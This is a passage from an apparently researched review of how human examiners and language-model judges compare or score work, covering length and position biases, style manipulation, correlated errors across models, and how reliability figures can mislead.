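Yang said the rubric for a deposition task awarded points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript. A memo could analyze those phrases much more deeply without earning another point. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities in Claude's instructions, but most of those matched completeness. Analytical depth and nuance, which were also in the instructions, affected the score much less.

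An audience member asked Yang whether the rubrics weren't good enough. Yang answered that they were better than most because experts had written them, but agreed that a full answer would need a test with the best possible rubrics. Even a well-made rubric can be unsuitable for comparing drafts. Harvey designed these to measure how much of a lawyer's work the model had completed, and three competent drafts by the same model may all have completed about the same amount.

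The levels are also open to doubt. If "excellent" documents really were better legal work, experienced lawyers should have recognized them at least as often as junior ones, but lawyers with four to seven years' experience picked the intended document in 74% of comparisons, compared with 68% for those with eight to eleven years and 56% for those with twenty or more. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so this may be chance, but we would also see this pattern if senior lawyers cared less for long and elaborate memos.

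### Reversing the length

In all 30 tasks, the excellent documents were the longest on average and the intermediate ones the shortest. An excellent document was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again.

The excellent document in each pair stayed the same. Claude rewrote the other document at its original quality setting, but with a target length that reversed the gap in word count. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the other had 1,200, the new version would have about 2,800. The lawyers preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of these pairs before the change and in 43.7% afterward.

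A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that reverses with length, L, and a part that doesn't, Q:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length is associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%. Under this model, lawyers would prefer the excellent document 57% of the time if the two were equally long.

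That is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Length may have affected the rubric scores too, and the follow-up collected none for the lengthened documents, so we can't tell how much of comparison's lead would remain.

One possible explanation for the 66% is that a model asked for 2,800 words instead of 1,200 adds useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to change their minds. The size of the gap also made no clear difference in the original study, where lawyers picked the intended document 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest. Yang and colleagues say their data can't separate a bias toward length from real differences in substance. But if extra length can make an "intermediate" memo better than an "excellent" one, the quality settings are a poor guide to quality, and recovering the intended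 order is less of an achievement.

Yang and colleagues also tested documents that varied across the six qualities. One might be strong on depth but weak on precision, as real memos often are. GPT-5.4 matched the intended order on 58% of these pairs when it compared the documents directly and 45% when it used a rubric. The advantage of comparison doesn't seem to depend on all six qualities rising together, but no lawyers judged the mixed documents.

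### A rubric is only one kind of rating

The lawyers gave an overall opinion when comparing two documents, but worked through as many as 26 separate criteria when rating a single one. Either the number of documents or the use of separate criteria could have produced the result.

One explanation Yang and colleagues offer is that experienced lawyers recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance. This is a reason to ask for overall opinions, which a lawyer can also give about a single memo by scoring it out of ten. Nobody in the study did that, which matters because quick marks in Walland and Benton's experiment did about as well as comparison in less time. An overall score might also take a lawyer no longer than the 1.92 minutes a comparison took.

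With models, the wording of the rating task can make a large difference. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) had four models judge 12 AI systems and found that the judges disagreed much less when choosing between two answers than when scoring answers from 0 to 5 with a generic rubric. But replacing that rubric with the rating instructions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, raised the highest reliability that scoring could achieve with any number of questions, from 0.623 to 0.798. The paper calls the generic rubric the worst case of rating rather than a typical one.

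Rubrics also have uses other than recovering an order. *SoK* cites the JudgmentBench result and still recommends rubrics as the default for law exams, because a candidate can see which criterion they lost points on and contest it.

### Whether people and models share an advantage

Lawyers and eight models from several companies all recovered the intended order better by comparing work than by scoring it with Harvey's rubrics. This is good evidence that the result isn't specific to one kind of judge, but weaker evidence that people and models gain from comparing for the same reason. Deductions explain much of GPT-5.4's poor rubric result but very little of the lawyers'. Also, only the lawyers took part in the length reversal, so we don't know how many of the models would have changed their preferences too.

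GPT-5.4 also didn't agree closely with the lawyers. For each task, Yang and colleagues correlated GPT-5.4's pooled ranking of the three levels with the lawyers' ranking. The average correlation was 0.375 for comparison and 0.200 for rubrics. Since the lawyers' comparisons almost reproduced the intended order, the 0.375 mostly reflects that GPT-5.4 recovered that order only moderately well (0.421). The 0.200 is small enough to be due to chance.

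The smaller GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the lawyers' comparisons better than GPT-5.4 did, at 0.611. Its choices were also easier to predict from surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. Predictions from these features scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini's comparisons also matched the intended levels most often, at 70%, followed by the lawyers' at 67% and GPT-5.4's at 60%. Three judges are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what we would expect if much of the shared advantage came from a shared response to how the documents looked.

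## What sways a judge who compares: length, order and surface features

The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study no longer preferred the "excellent" documents when the weaker ones were longer. Researchers have looked for similar influences on examiners and language models. They have tested models more often because it is easy to change one feature of a text and have a model judge it again.

### The dispute over validity

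Supporters of comparative judgment sometimes treat agreement among judges as proof of validity. In 2009 Pollitt asked what better evidence there could be than many judges agreeing that the same piece is better. Kate Kelly, Mary Richardson and Talia Isaacs call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and criticize it in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*. If scores are valid because they pool expert opinion, researchers need to say who counts as an expert, but they rarely do. They also sometimes remove judges who disagree with the rest, which is hard to reconcile with valuing a range of expert views.

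In a 2015 study by McMahon and Jones, pupils and teachers separately compared pupils' work on a chemistry experiment. Reliability was 0.893 for the pupils' scale and 0.874 for the teachers'. But the pupils gave priority to factual recall and the teachers to scientific explanation. A school couldn't tell from the reliability figures alone which of these it was measuring.

Kelly and colleagues cite work by Ian Jones and Matthew Inglis as an example of the intrinsic validity argument. In *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023), Jones and Inglis replied that they had never relied on this argument and agreed it would be a weak basis for reforming exams. One of the cited studies was a randomized trial that measured results with both comparative judgment and a standard test, to check one against the other.

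When secondary pupils answered open-ended mathematics questions, their numeracy predicted their comparison scores, but their written communication did not. Among primary pupils, both did. So comparison seems to have measured mathematics in the secondary pupils but partly writing skill in the primary pupils. This supports the one point both sides agree on, that researchers have to test validity for each use.

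### What examiners do when they compare

In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?* (Leech and Chambers, 2022), ten experienced examiners ranked GCSE physical education scripts in packs of four while thinking aloud. They were told not to re-mark the scripts, but seven consulted the mark scheme, and three marked the answers and added up the totals. One of those three never referred to the other scripts in the pack, and only one of the ten examiners skimmed the scripts.

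The exam had many short questions, which can tempt judges to add up marks. Leech and Chambers also surveyed 108 judges across several subjects and found that re-marking was somewhat more common on papers with many short questions.

Judges found it hard to choose between scripts with different strengths, for example when one pupil was better at reading and the other at writing. A mark scheme settles this by fixing how many marks each part is worth. In a comparison, each judge decides how much each part counts, and may also give weight to things that shouldn't count.

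### Handwriting and blank answers

In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, Chambers and Cunningham (2022) tested this in the same exercise. Volunteers copied out 40 scripts so that each had two versions that differed in one feature but deserved the same mark. Each examiner saw only one version of a script. The table converts the differences in comparison scores into approximate marks out of 60. The 95% ranges are calculated from the reported standard errors.

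| Change to the script | Average effect in marks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting made easier to read | +4.7 | −0.1 to +9.4 |
| Wrong answers replaced with blanks | −5.2 | −9.6 to −0.8 |
| Spelling, punctuation and grammar improved | +1.3 | −2.3 to +4.8 |
| Crossings-out and insertions tidied up | +1.0 | −6.4 to +8.3 |

A blank and a wrong answer both score zero under the mark scheme, but the examiners ranked scripts with blanks lower. Handwriting probably mattered too, although some of the scripts used to test it were so hard to read that examiners couldn't tell whether an answer was right. The result for untidiness is too imprecise to rule out an effect, because there were only ten scripts for each feature.

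*The effect of manipulating features of examinees scripts on their perceived quality* describes a similar, earlier experiment by Bramley with six judges and chemistry scripts. Chambers and Cunningham report that blanks lowered a script's judged quality by about two marks in that experiment, which was not statistically significant, and that the quality of written English had little influence.

Neither experiment shows that comparison made these biases worse, since nobody marked the altered scripts in the ordinary way. Older studies of British exam marking found no effect of handwriting on grades. One of the ten examiners suggested that reading a whole paper, as judges do when comparing, leaves more room for prejudice about handwriting than marking everyone's answer to question one, then everyone's answer to question two.

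No More Marking's *Comparative Judgement compared with traditional writing assessments* argues instead that handwriting bias is more likely in traditional marking, because only one teacher sees each script. But pooling teachers' judgements can't remove a dislike of messy writing that most of them share. The company's *Can AI solve handwriting bias* quotes experienced examiners who took scruffy writing as a sign that a pupil couldn't be bothered.

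Models that read typed transcripts can't see handwriting, but they can still respond to length and tone. GCSE examiners also responded to length, though no more when comparing than when marking.

### A confident wrong answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features sway models more when they compare answers than when they rate each one separately. The researchers used four freely downloadable models to judge pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. They first recorded which answer each judge preferred, both by direct comparison and by separate ratings from 1 to 7. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering, with instructions to leave the content unchanged, including any errors.

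A judgment counted as a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and ratings in about 9%. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

In one MT-Bench question, some people board a bus at the terminal. At the first stop, half of them get off and 4 get on. At the second, 6 get off and 8 get on, which leaves 25 on the bus. The number who boarded at the terminal is 38, because 19 + 4 − 6 + 8 = 25, but a chatbot answered 15. In an assertive version of that answer, it is "indisputable" that 15 people boarded. Both versions are equally wrong and deserve the same mark.

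Now suppose a rival answer is also wrong but has slightly more sensible working. To use invented numbers, the judge's impression is 2.2 out of 7 for the rival and 2.0 for the original bus answer. If a confident tone adds 0.3, the rewritten answer rises to 2.3 and beats the rival. Rounded to whole marks, all three answers get a 2, so the ratings don't change.

When a judge compares two answers, what they share doesn't affect the choice. Here both are wrong, so the judge chooses by tone, even though it gives tone little weight. Rating in whole marks hides the effect of tone, but also the real difference of 0.2 between the rival and the original.

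*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found a similar effect in a model that judges recorded speech. Making a recording louder did not change its score when the model rated recordings one at a time, but when the model compared pairs, it preferred the louder version 59% of the time.

Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of answers that followed the same formatting rules equally well and differed only in style. The judges' ratings of the two answers tied in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they could declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases.

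A further test makes it less likely that these results only show that ratings are insensitive. In each pair, one answer followed three formatting rules that software could check, and the other broke at least one. Comparison and rating both usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. Ratings stayed about as accurate as before.

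The 35% may still overstate the effect of style. Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites flipped almost the same share of comparisons (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), so part of the effect may come from having a newer model rewrite the answer, whatever the style. A neutral rewrite would have measured that part.

It is also difficult to change only the style. In a published example about Arctic weather, one rule forbids saying "yes" or "no", but the assertive version uses the word "no" twice, so a judge would be right to prefer the plain version.

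Developers could exploit this weakness. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, and those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking built from comparisons. The ranking changed less when the researchers derived wins and losses from ratings, much as Benton and Gallacher had done with examiners' marks.

### Does seeing both answers change the judgment?

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already argued that comparison amplifies models' biases. They used ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 319 trick pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not follow it. The table gives the percentage of the models' verdicts that matched people's.

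| Judge | Trick pairs: rating | Trick pairs: comparison | Ordinary pairs: rating | Ordinary pairs: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Rating did better on the trick pairs, and comparison did better on the ordinary ones. Its lead there comes partly from the scoring, because ratings on the ordinary pairs could tie, and a tie counted as wrong whenever people had a preference.

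For the trick pairs, Jeong and colleagues used averages weighted by the model's probabilities, so rounding can't explain why rating did better there. Seeing the two answers together may change how much weight the judge gives to their surface features. Thurstone similarly worried that contrast could change how a sample looked next to its neighbor.

Their proposed remedy, PrePair, is good evidence for this. The model first analyzes each answer without seeing the other, then uses both analyses to choose. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the trick pairs rose from 48.6% to 70.8%. When the model wrote the same kind of analyses with both answers in view, accuracy reached only 61.4%. For GPT-4o, analyzing the answers separately rather than together made no difference.

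Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts. In 64, the model correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose.

It is sometimes debatable whether a judgment is wrong. One task was to write a witty headline for an article about a study that found spinach can increase intelligence. People preferred "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?", but many readers would agree with the model, which preferred a headline that began "Spinach It To Win" and stated the finding.

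Rating's advantage on trick pairs shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 to 2 with GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller with current models. None of the 2026 tests below repeats the full experiment, but several measure how length and order affect newer judges.

### Length in newer judges

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the time. They then had the summarizing models rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The typical gap between winner and loser fell from about 13 words to one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

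Some of the original 74% may have been deserved, since 13 extra words can hold another fact. *Judging the Judges* (2026) better separates a preference for content from a preference for length, by padding some answers and cutting others short. Gemini and Llama models preferred padded answers, a Claude model slightly preferred the unpadded ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All of them usually preferred a complete answer to a shortened one, so a longer answer can win because it contains more useful content.

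Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found hardly any correlation between length and verdict in 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6; the highest was 0.010. They used one set of instructions and switched the models' reasoning off, and they warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared. Together, these results suggest the bias depends on the judge and the task.

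### Which answer comes first

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, researchers show a judge the same pair in both orders. A consistent judge picks the same answer both times. If the judge instead picks whichever answer comes first both times, or whichever comes second, the order determined the choice.

Some changes in a judge's choice are random. Shi, Ma and colleagues, in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, therefore measured whether a judge repeats its choice when nothing has changed, whether it keeps its choice after the answers are swapped, and whether the changes in its choice favor one position.

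The size of the bias varies widely between models. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 chose its favored slot 50.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 58.3% and the small model Qwen 3 8B 69.2%. Yet Qwen had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, meaning it gave nearly the same verdicts each time, so repeating the question in the same order would have made it look like an excellent judge despite its bias.

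A model doesn't always favor the same position either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini usually chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where it compared summaries, its verdict changed with the order in 329 cases, and in 273 of those it chose the one shown second in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of 908 such cases and chose the one shown first in both orders only once. In Norman and colleagues' test, however, it chose its favored position just 54% of the time.

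The layout of the prompt may explain some of this. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. The order of the summaries decided the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and layout.

Those summaries were hard to tell apart. Position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This is a particular problem for adaptive pairing, which is designed to pick close pairs.

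Order affects people's judgments too. In 1967 Koh found that listeners tended to prefer the first of two unpleasant musical excerpts but the second of two pleasant ones. One examiner whom Leech and Chambers watched opened a different script first in each pack, because otherwise "all the A's" ended up on top. But nobody seems to have published how often examiners change their minds when the order of two essays is reversed, so we can't say whether models are worse. Software can protect human judgments by varying the order between judges, so that an order effect adds noise without favoring any particular essay.

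### What swapping leaves in place

The usual remedy for order effects in models, which Shibata and Miyamura used, is to ask in both orders and count contradictory answers as a tie, but this can leave many pairs undecided. Zarei and colleagues found that it also helps to offer "equal" as an answer and have the judge consider each criterion before deciding. Together, these two changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. That makes the judge more consistent, but it doesn't necessarily make it agree better with people.

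Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judging a pair in both orders and averaging the results can remove most of the effect of position bias, but not all of it. Suppose essay A is better than essay B by 0.5 logits, and the judge adds 1 logit to whichever essay comes second. A wins 82% of the time when it comes second and 38% when it comes first. The average is 60%, close to the 62% that A would win with no position bias.

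Now suppose B is longer, and the judge adds 0.8 logits for length. A wins 67% of the time when shown second and 21% when shown first, an average of 44%. Swapping the order doesn't remove the length bias, because B is longer in either position. Tripathi and colleagues combined both orders and, in their formatting test, also told the judges to ignore length and position, but style still swayed the judges.

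Comparing therefore removes a judge's severity, as it did with Hill, but not a taste for length, which favors only one of the two essays. Adding judges makes the result worse if they all have this taste. One judge picks the better essay 44% of the time, but the majority of 101 such judges, deciding independently, picks it only about 11% of the time. Neither reliability figures nor swapping the order of the essays would reveal the problem. To detect a shared preference, researchers have to change the preferred feature and see whether the verdicts change, or check the scores against a measure that the preference doesn't affect.

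## Whether repeated calls to a language model count as separate judges

Pooling many judges improves comparative judgment because mistakes the judges don't share partly cancel out. A thousand decisions from one language model may count as coming from only one judge. Adding other models helps less than adding the same number of independent judges would, because different models often make the same mistakes.

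### How shared errors limit an average

Suppose *k* judgments of an essay each have an error with variance σ², and any two of these errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of their average:

error variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*]

More judgments shrink only the second term. The table shows the result when σ² is 1.

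| Judgments | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

Ten judgments with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, independent ones. If the correlation is ρ, no number of judgments can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, or two here.

### Calling one model again

A model's error in judging an essay has one part that varies from call to call and another that stays the same, such as overrating the essay because it is long. Averaging repeated calls reduces only the part that varies.

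Sunkavalli had each model mark every essay at least three times. One or two calls were enough for a stable score, but averaging the calls did not make the marks accurate. On three of four sets of English essays, the averaged marks were further from a trained examiner's marks than a second examiner's were. A more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave identical ratings in three runs 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama agreed less with people.

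Some models vary a lot between runs on some tasks. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, the chatbot test. Repeated calls help in such cases, although *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that the gain tails off after about 20 calls. Even then, one model's calls share much of their error. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked models to predict which of two versions of a product would do better in an experiment. The 16 votes from a single judge correlated at 0.34 to 0.51, so together they were worth about two independent votes.

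In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), running one cheap model three times and accepting a proof only if it passed every time recovered much of the benefit of using several models. This doesn't necessarily mean the three runs acted as separate judges. Requiring three passes also makes the judge stricter, which helps if a single run is too lenient, even when the runs share most of their errors.

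In comparative judgment, a model usually compares an essay with a different one each time, so the calls aren't exact repeats, and the model's errors about the other essays average out. But if the model overrates essay A for its length, that error affects every comparison involving A. Twenty teachers would probably differ in how much they care about length, so pooling their decisions would reduce the error.

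### High reliability from a repeated mistake

Suppose a model's comparisons give a scale separation reliability of 0.70, and a researcher then asks the model about each pair ten times. If the model always gives the same answers, the repeats add no information, and the counts of wins and losses are simply multiplied by ten. The scores don't change, but their estimated error variance falls to a tenth because the formula counts each repeat as an independent comparison. The reliability therefore rises from 0.70 to 0.97.

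The coefficient can also mislead when every comparison uses a different pair. Suppose the essays' quality and the model's lasting errors each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. Suppose also that after 20 comparisons per essay, random error adds 0.2 to the variance of the scores. The coefficient counts the lasting errors as real differences between essays, so it is 2 / 2.2 = 0.91, but the scores correlate with quality at only √(1 / 2.2) = 0.67. More comparisons would push the coefficient toward 1, while the correlation could never exceed 0.71.

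Choosing pairs adaptively could further inflate the reliability figure by stretching the scale, as it did with examiners. When the software presents a close pair again, a second examiner may disagree with the first, but the same model will probably repeat its earlier choice.

A low coefficient can be just as misleading. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's verdicts. It was 0.523 for the correct verdicts, which Zhu knew from having written the answers to order. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

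That undermines fixed thresholds for judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a different coefficient, treats values above 0.7 as acceptable, and takes a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this coefficient also depends on how varied the answers are, so the same model could pass on one set and fail on another.

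### Different models, same mistakes

Adding other models is the obvious remedy for one model's lasting errors, but how well it works depends on how often the models are wrong on the same comparisons.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Random picking is a low benchmark because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also converge on those.

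Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language models' errors overlap when they act as judges. Nine models from seven companies chose the better of two chatbot answers in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a test with known correct choices. Their errors correlated at 0.44, so the nine were worth about two independent judges. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single model was right 95.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy did not change the majority's accuracy.

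Kohli also compared models with people on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. The human figure comes from a simulation that draws ten answers to each question independently from the answers of 100 people. It falls short of ten only because some questions are harder than others, and part of the models' shared error probably has the same cause. The simulation leaves out habits that make one person err in the same way on many questions.

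Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
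| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three most accurate models come from different companies but share the most errors. Adding small models makes the panel's errors more independent but leaves it less accurate than those three alone, so adding independent judges helps only if they are accurate enough.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the high correlation. Suppose 4% of the key's answers are wrong, and good judges all choose the better answer in those pairs. Their correct choices would be marked as shared errors. Judges with 92% measured accuracy would then show a correlation of about 0.48 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among small models, but those models err on more than a third of pairs, so a few wrong labels affect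 their correlation much less.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested how closely the votes of 32 models matched the split in people's answers to ambiguous questions. Together, the models did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would do no better than four people.

Small panels get most of the benefit of using more than one judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that adding a second judge reduced bias more than any later addition, and that panels did better when their members also used different prompts and rating scales. But a panel that beats its average member may not beat its best one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median rating of several models on seven sets of work, and the median was not clearly more accurate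 than the best single judge on any of them.

### A jury that weights its members

Without human scores, a researcher can't tell which model judges best. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate each model's reliability from the comparisons alone. They used eight small open-weight models and three collections of texts that people had already scored: 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles (SummEval), six possible replies in each of 60 conversations (Topical-Chat), and passages that might answer search questions (NovelEval). Each model compared every pair in both orders and gave a probability that the first text was better.

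With equal weighting, the researchers average the eight models' probabilities for each pair and fit one Bradley–Terry model. Their own method, BT-σ, keeps one score *s* per text but gives each judge *k* a number σk:

chance that judge *k* prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−((sA − sB)/σk))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a judge with a σ of 0.5 prefers A 88% of the time, and a judge with a σ of 2 only 62%. Software finds the scores and σ values that best fit all the probabilities. The more sharply a judge's probability of preferring an item rises with that item's lead in the shared scores, the smaller the judge's σ and the greater their influence on the scores, so a judge who seems to choose at random gets a large σ and little influence.

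The table gives rank correlations with the human scores. The first column is the average for the eight models when each works alone.

| Texts | Average judge | Best judge | Jury, equal weights | Jury, BT-σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.386 | 0.504 | 0.494 | 0.505 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.405 | 0.637 | 0.585 | 0.599 |
| NovelEval | 0.396 | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.469 |

Pooling the models helped much more than weighting them. The equal-weight jury beat the average judge by 0.06 to 0.18, and weighting added another 0.01 to 0.02. The NovelEval results are the weakest evidence because they cover only seven of the 21 questions. Qian and colleagues left out the other 14, on which the models' rankings were nearly unrelated to the human ones.

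The best individual judge each time was Google's Gemma-2-9B. It did as well as the weighted jury on SummEval and better on Topical-Chat, where it scored 0.637 using only which reply won each comparison. With probabilities, which the jury used, it scored 0.594. The jury's advantage is that it needs no human scores, but a researcher with even a modest sample of them might do as well by finding the best model and using it alone.

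The weights track consistency more closely than accuracy. On SummEval, a judge's weight (1/σk) correlated at 0.72 with how well its rankings matched people's and at 0.90 with how rarely it contradicted itself. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the judges consistently prefer longer texts, the jury's ranking will still reflect that preference. BT-σ requires the models' probabilities, so Qian and colleagues couldn't test it on closed models, including those whose errors Hossain and colleagues found most alike.

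### Circular preferences

The contradictions are circular preferences, in which a judge prefers essay A to B, B to C, and C to A. No positions on a line can satisfy all three choices. The Bradley–Terry model still produces scores, but because each essay has one win and one loss, the scores are equal, just as they would be if the judge had found the essays equally good.

A judge who uses a single scale can still produce an occasional cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) through random error. A judge who tosses a coin for each decision produces one in 25% of all sets of three essays. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly does so 21% of the time if neighbouring essays are 0.5 logits apart, and 3% of the time if they are 2 logits apart. Researchers can repeat the three comparisons to check whether a cycle is random. If it keeps recurring, the judge is probably using different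 criteria for different pairs.

Published rates of cycles differ widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which used long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported higher figures, but it also counted contradictions involving ties and looked at sets of four or five answers.

| Judge | Sets of four with a contradiction | Sets of five with a contradiction |
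|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 15.2% |

Four answers contain four sets of three, and five answers contain ten. If contradictions were spread evenly, GPT-4o's figures would imply a contradiction in about 3% of sets of three.

Most of these contradictions came from ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This pattern is compatible with a single scale. If a judge notices only differences of more than one mark, essays worth 11.2, 10.6 and 10 will produce it. Wang and colleagues had also recorded a tie whenever swapping the two answers changed the verdict. When they instead added up the judge's probabilities from both orders and took the most likely result, GPT-4o's contradiction rate for sets of four fell to 2.8%. Its verdicts also matched the human-checked answers slightly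 more often.

Order effects can create cycles as well as ties. Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 0.44 for judgments of how engaging Topical-Chat replies were. With six replies and one winner per pair, at most 8 of the 20 sets of three can be circular, a rate of 0.40, so their count probably includes verdicts that changed with the order. In November 2026, Zarei and colleagues removed such verdicts before looking for cycles among summaries, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of the remaining sets of three. The rate is low partly because the removal mostly leaves pairs with a clear winner. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are most common among nearly equal items.

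Cycles can also appear when each judge's ranking is coherent. Suppose three judges rank the essays A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one model can produce cycles in the same way if different calls draw on different orderings. A single scale would then describe none of those orderings well, which is why Thurstone would pool people's judgments only if the people weren't divided into groups with different orderings.

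The absence of cycles is weak evidence of validity. A judge who always picks the longer essay never produces a cycle, because essays can be ranked by length. Such a judge would look perfectly consistent, and a method like BT-σ could give it a large weight if the other judges also tended to prefer longer essays.

### What a reliability report should contain

A report on model judges should start by stating which models and versions the researchers used, how many different pairs the models judged, how many times they judged each pair, and how often swapping the order of the two works changed the verdict. Readers can then tell repeated calls from new comparisons. The report should also count cycles separately from contradictions involving ties, because the two have different causes.

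To estimate split-half reliability, researchers should divide the models, not the calls, into two groups. Eight models can form two groups of four in 35 ways. If the researchers have only one model, splitting its calls measures repeatability, and they should report it as repeatability. It is doubtful that different versions of one model count as separate judges. The same doubt applies to models from different companies until someone has checked whether they make the same errors.

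Checking requires a sample with trusted answers, but the sample doesn't have to be large. Kohli's estimate of how many independent judges the panel was worth stabilized after about 200 items. Researchers can then report each model's accuracy, the correlation between the models' errors, and how the panel compares with its best member. Any significance test should count each pair once, however many models voted on it. In one set of simulated tests by Hossain and colleagues, a difference came out significant 79% of the time when every vote was treated as independent, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

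Scale separation reliability can still go in the report, next to the spread of the scores and the same coefficient for human judges on the same pairs. The report also needs an outside criterion that the models' shared errors don't affect. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that the model's scores rise with pupils' age, as they should. But older pupils probably also write more, so word counts might rise with age too. The multiple-choice writing test that Steedle and Ferrara used with human judges is a better check, because writing more doesn't raise anyone's mark on it.
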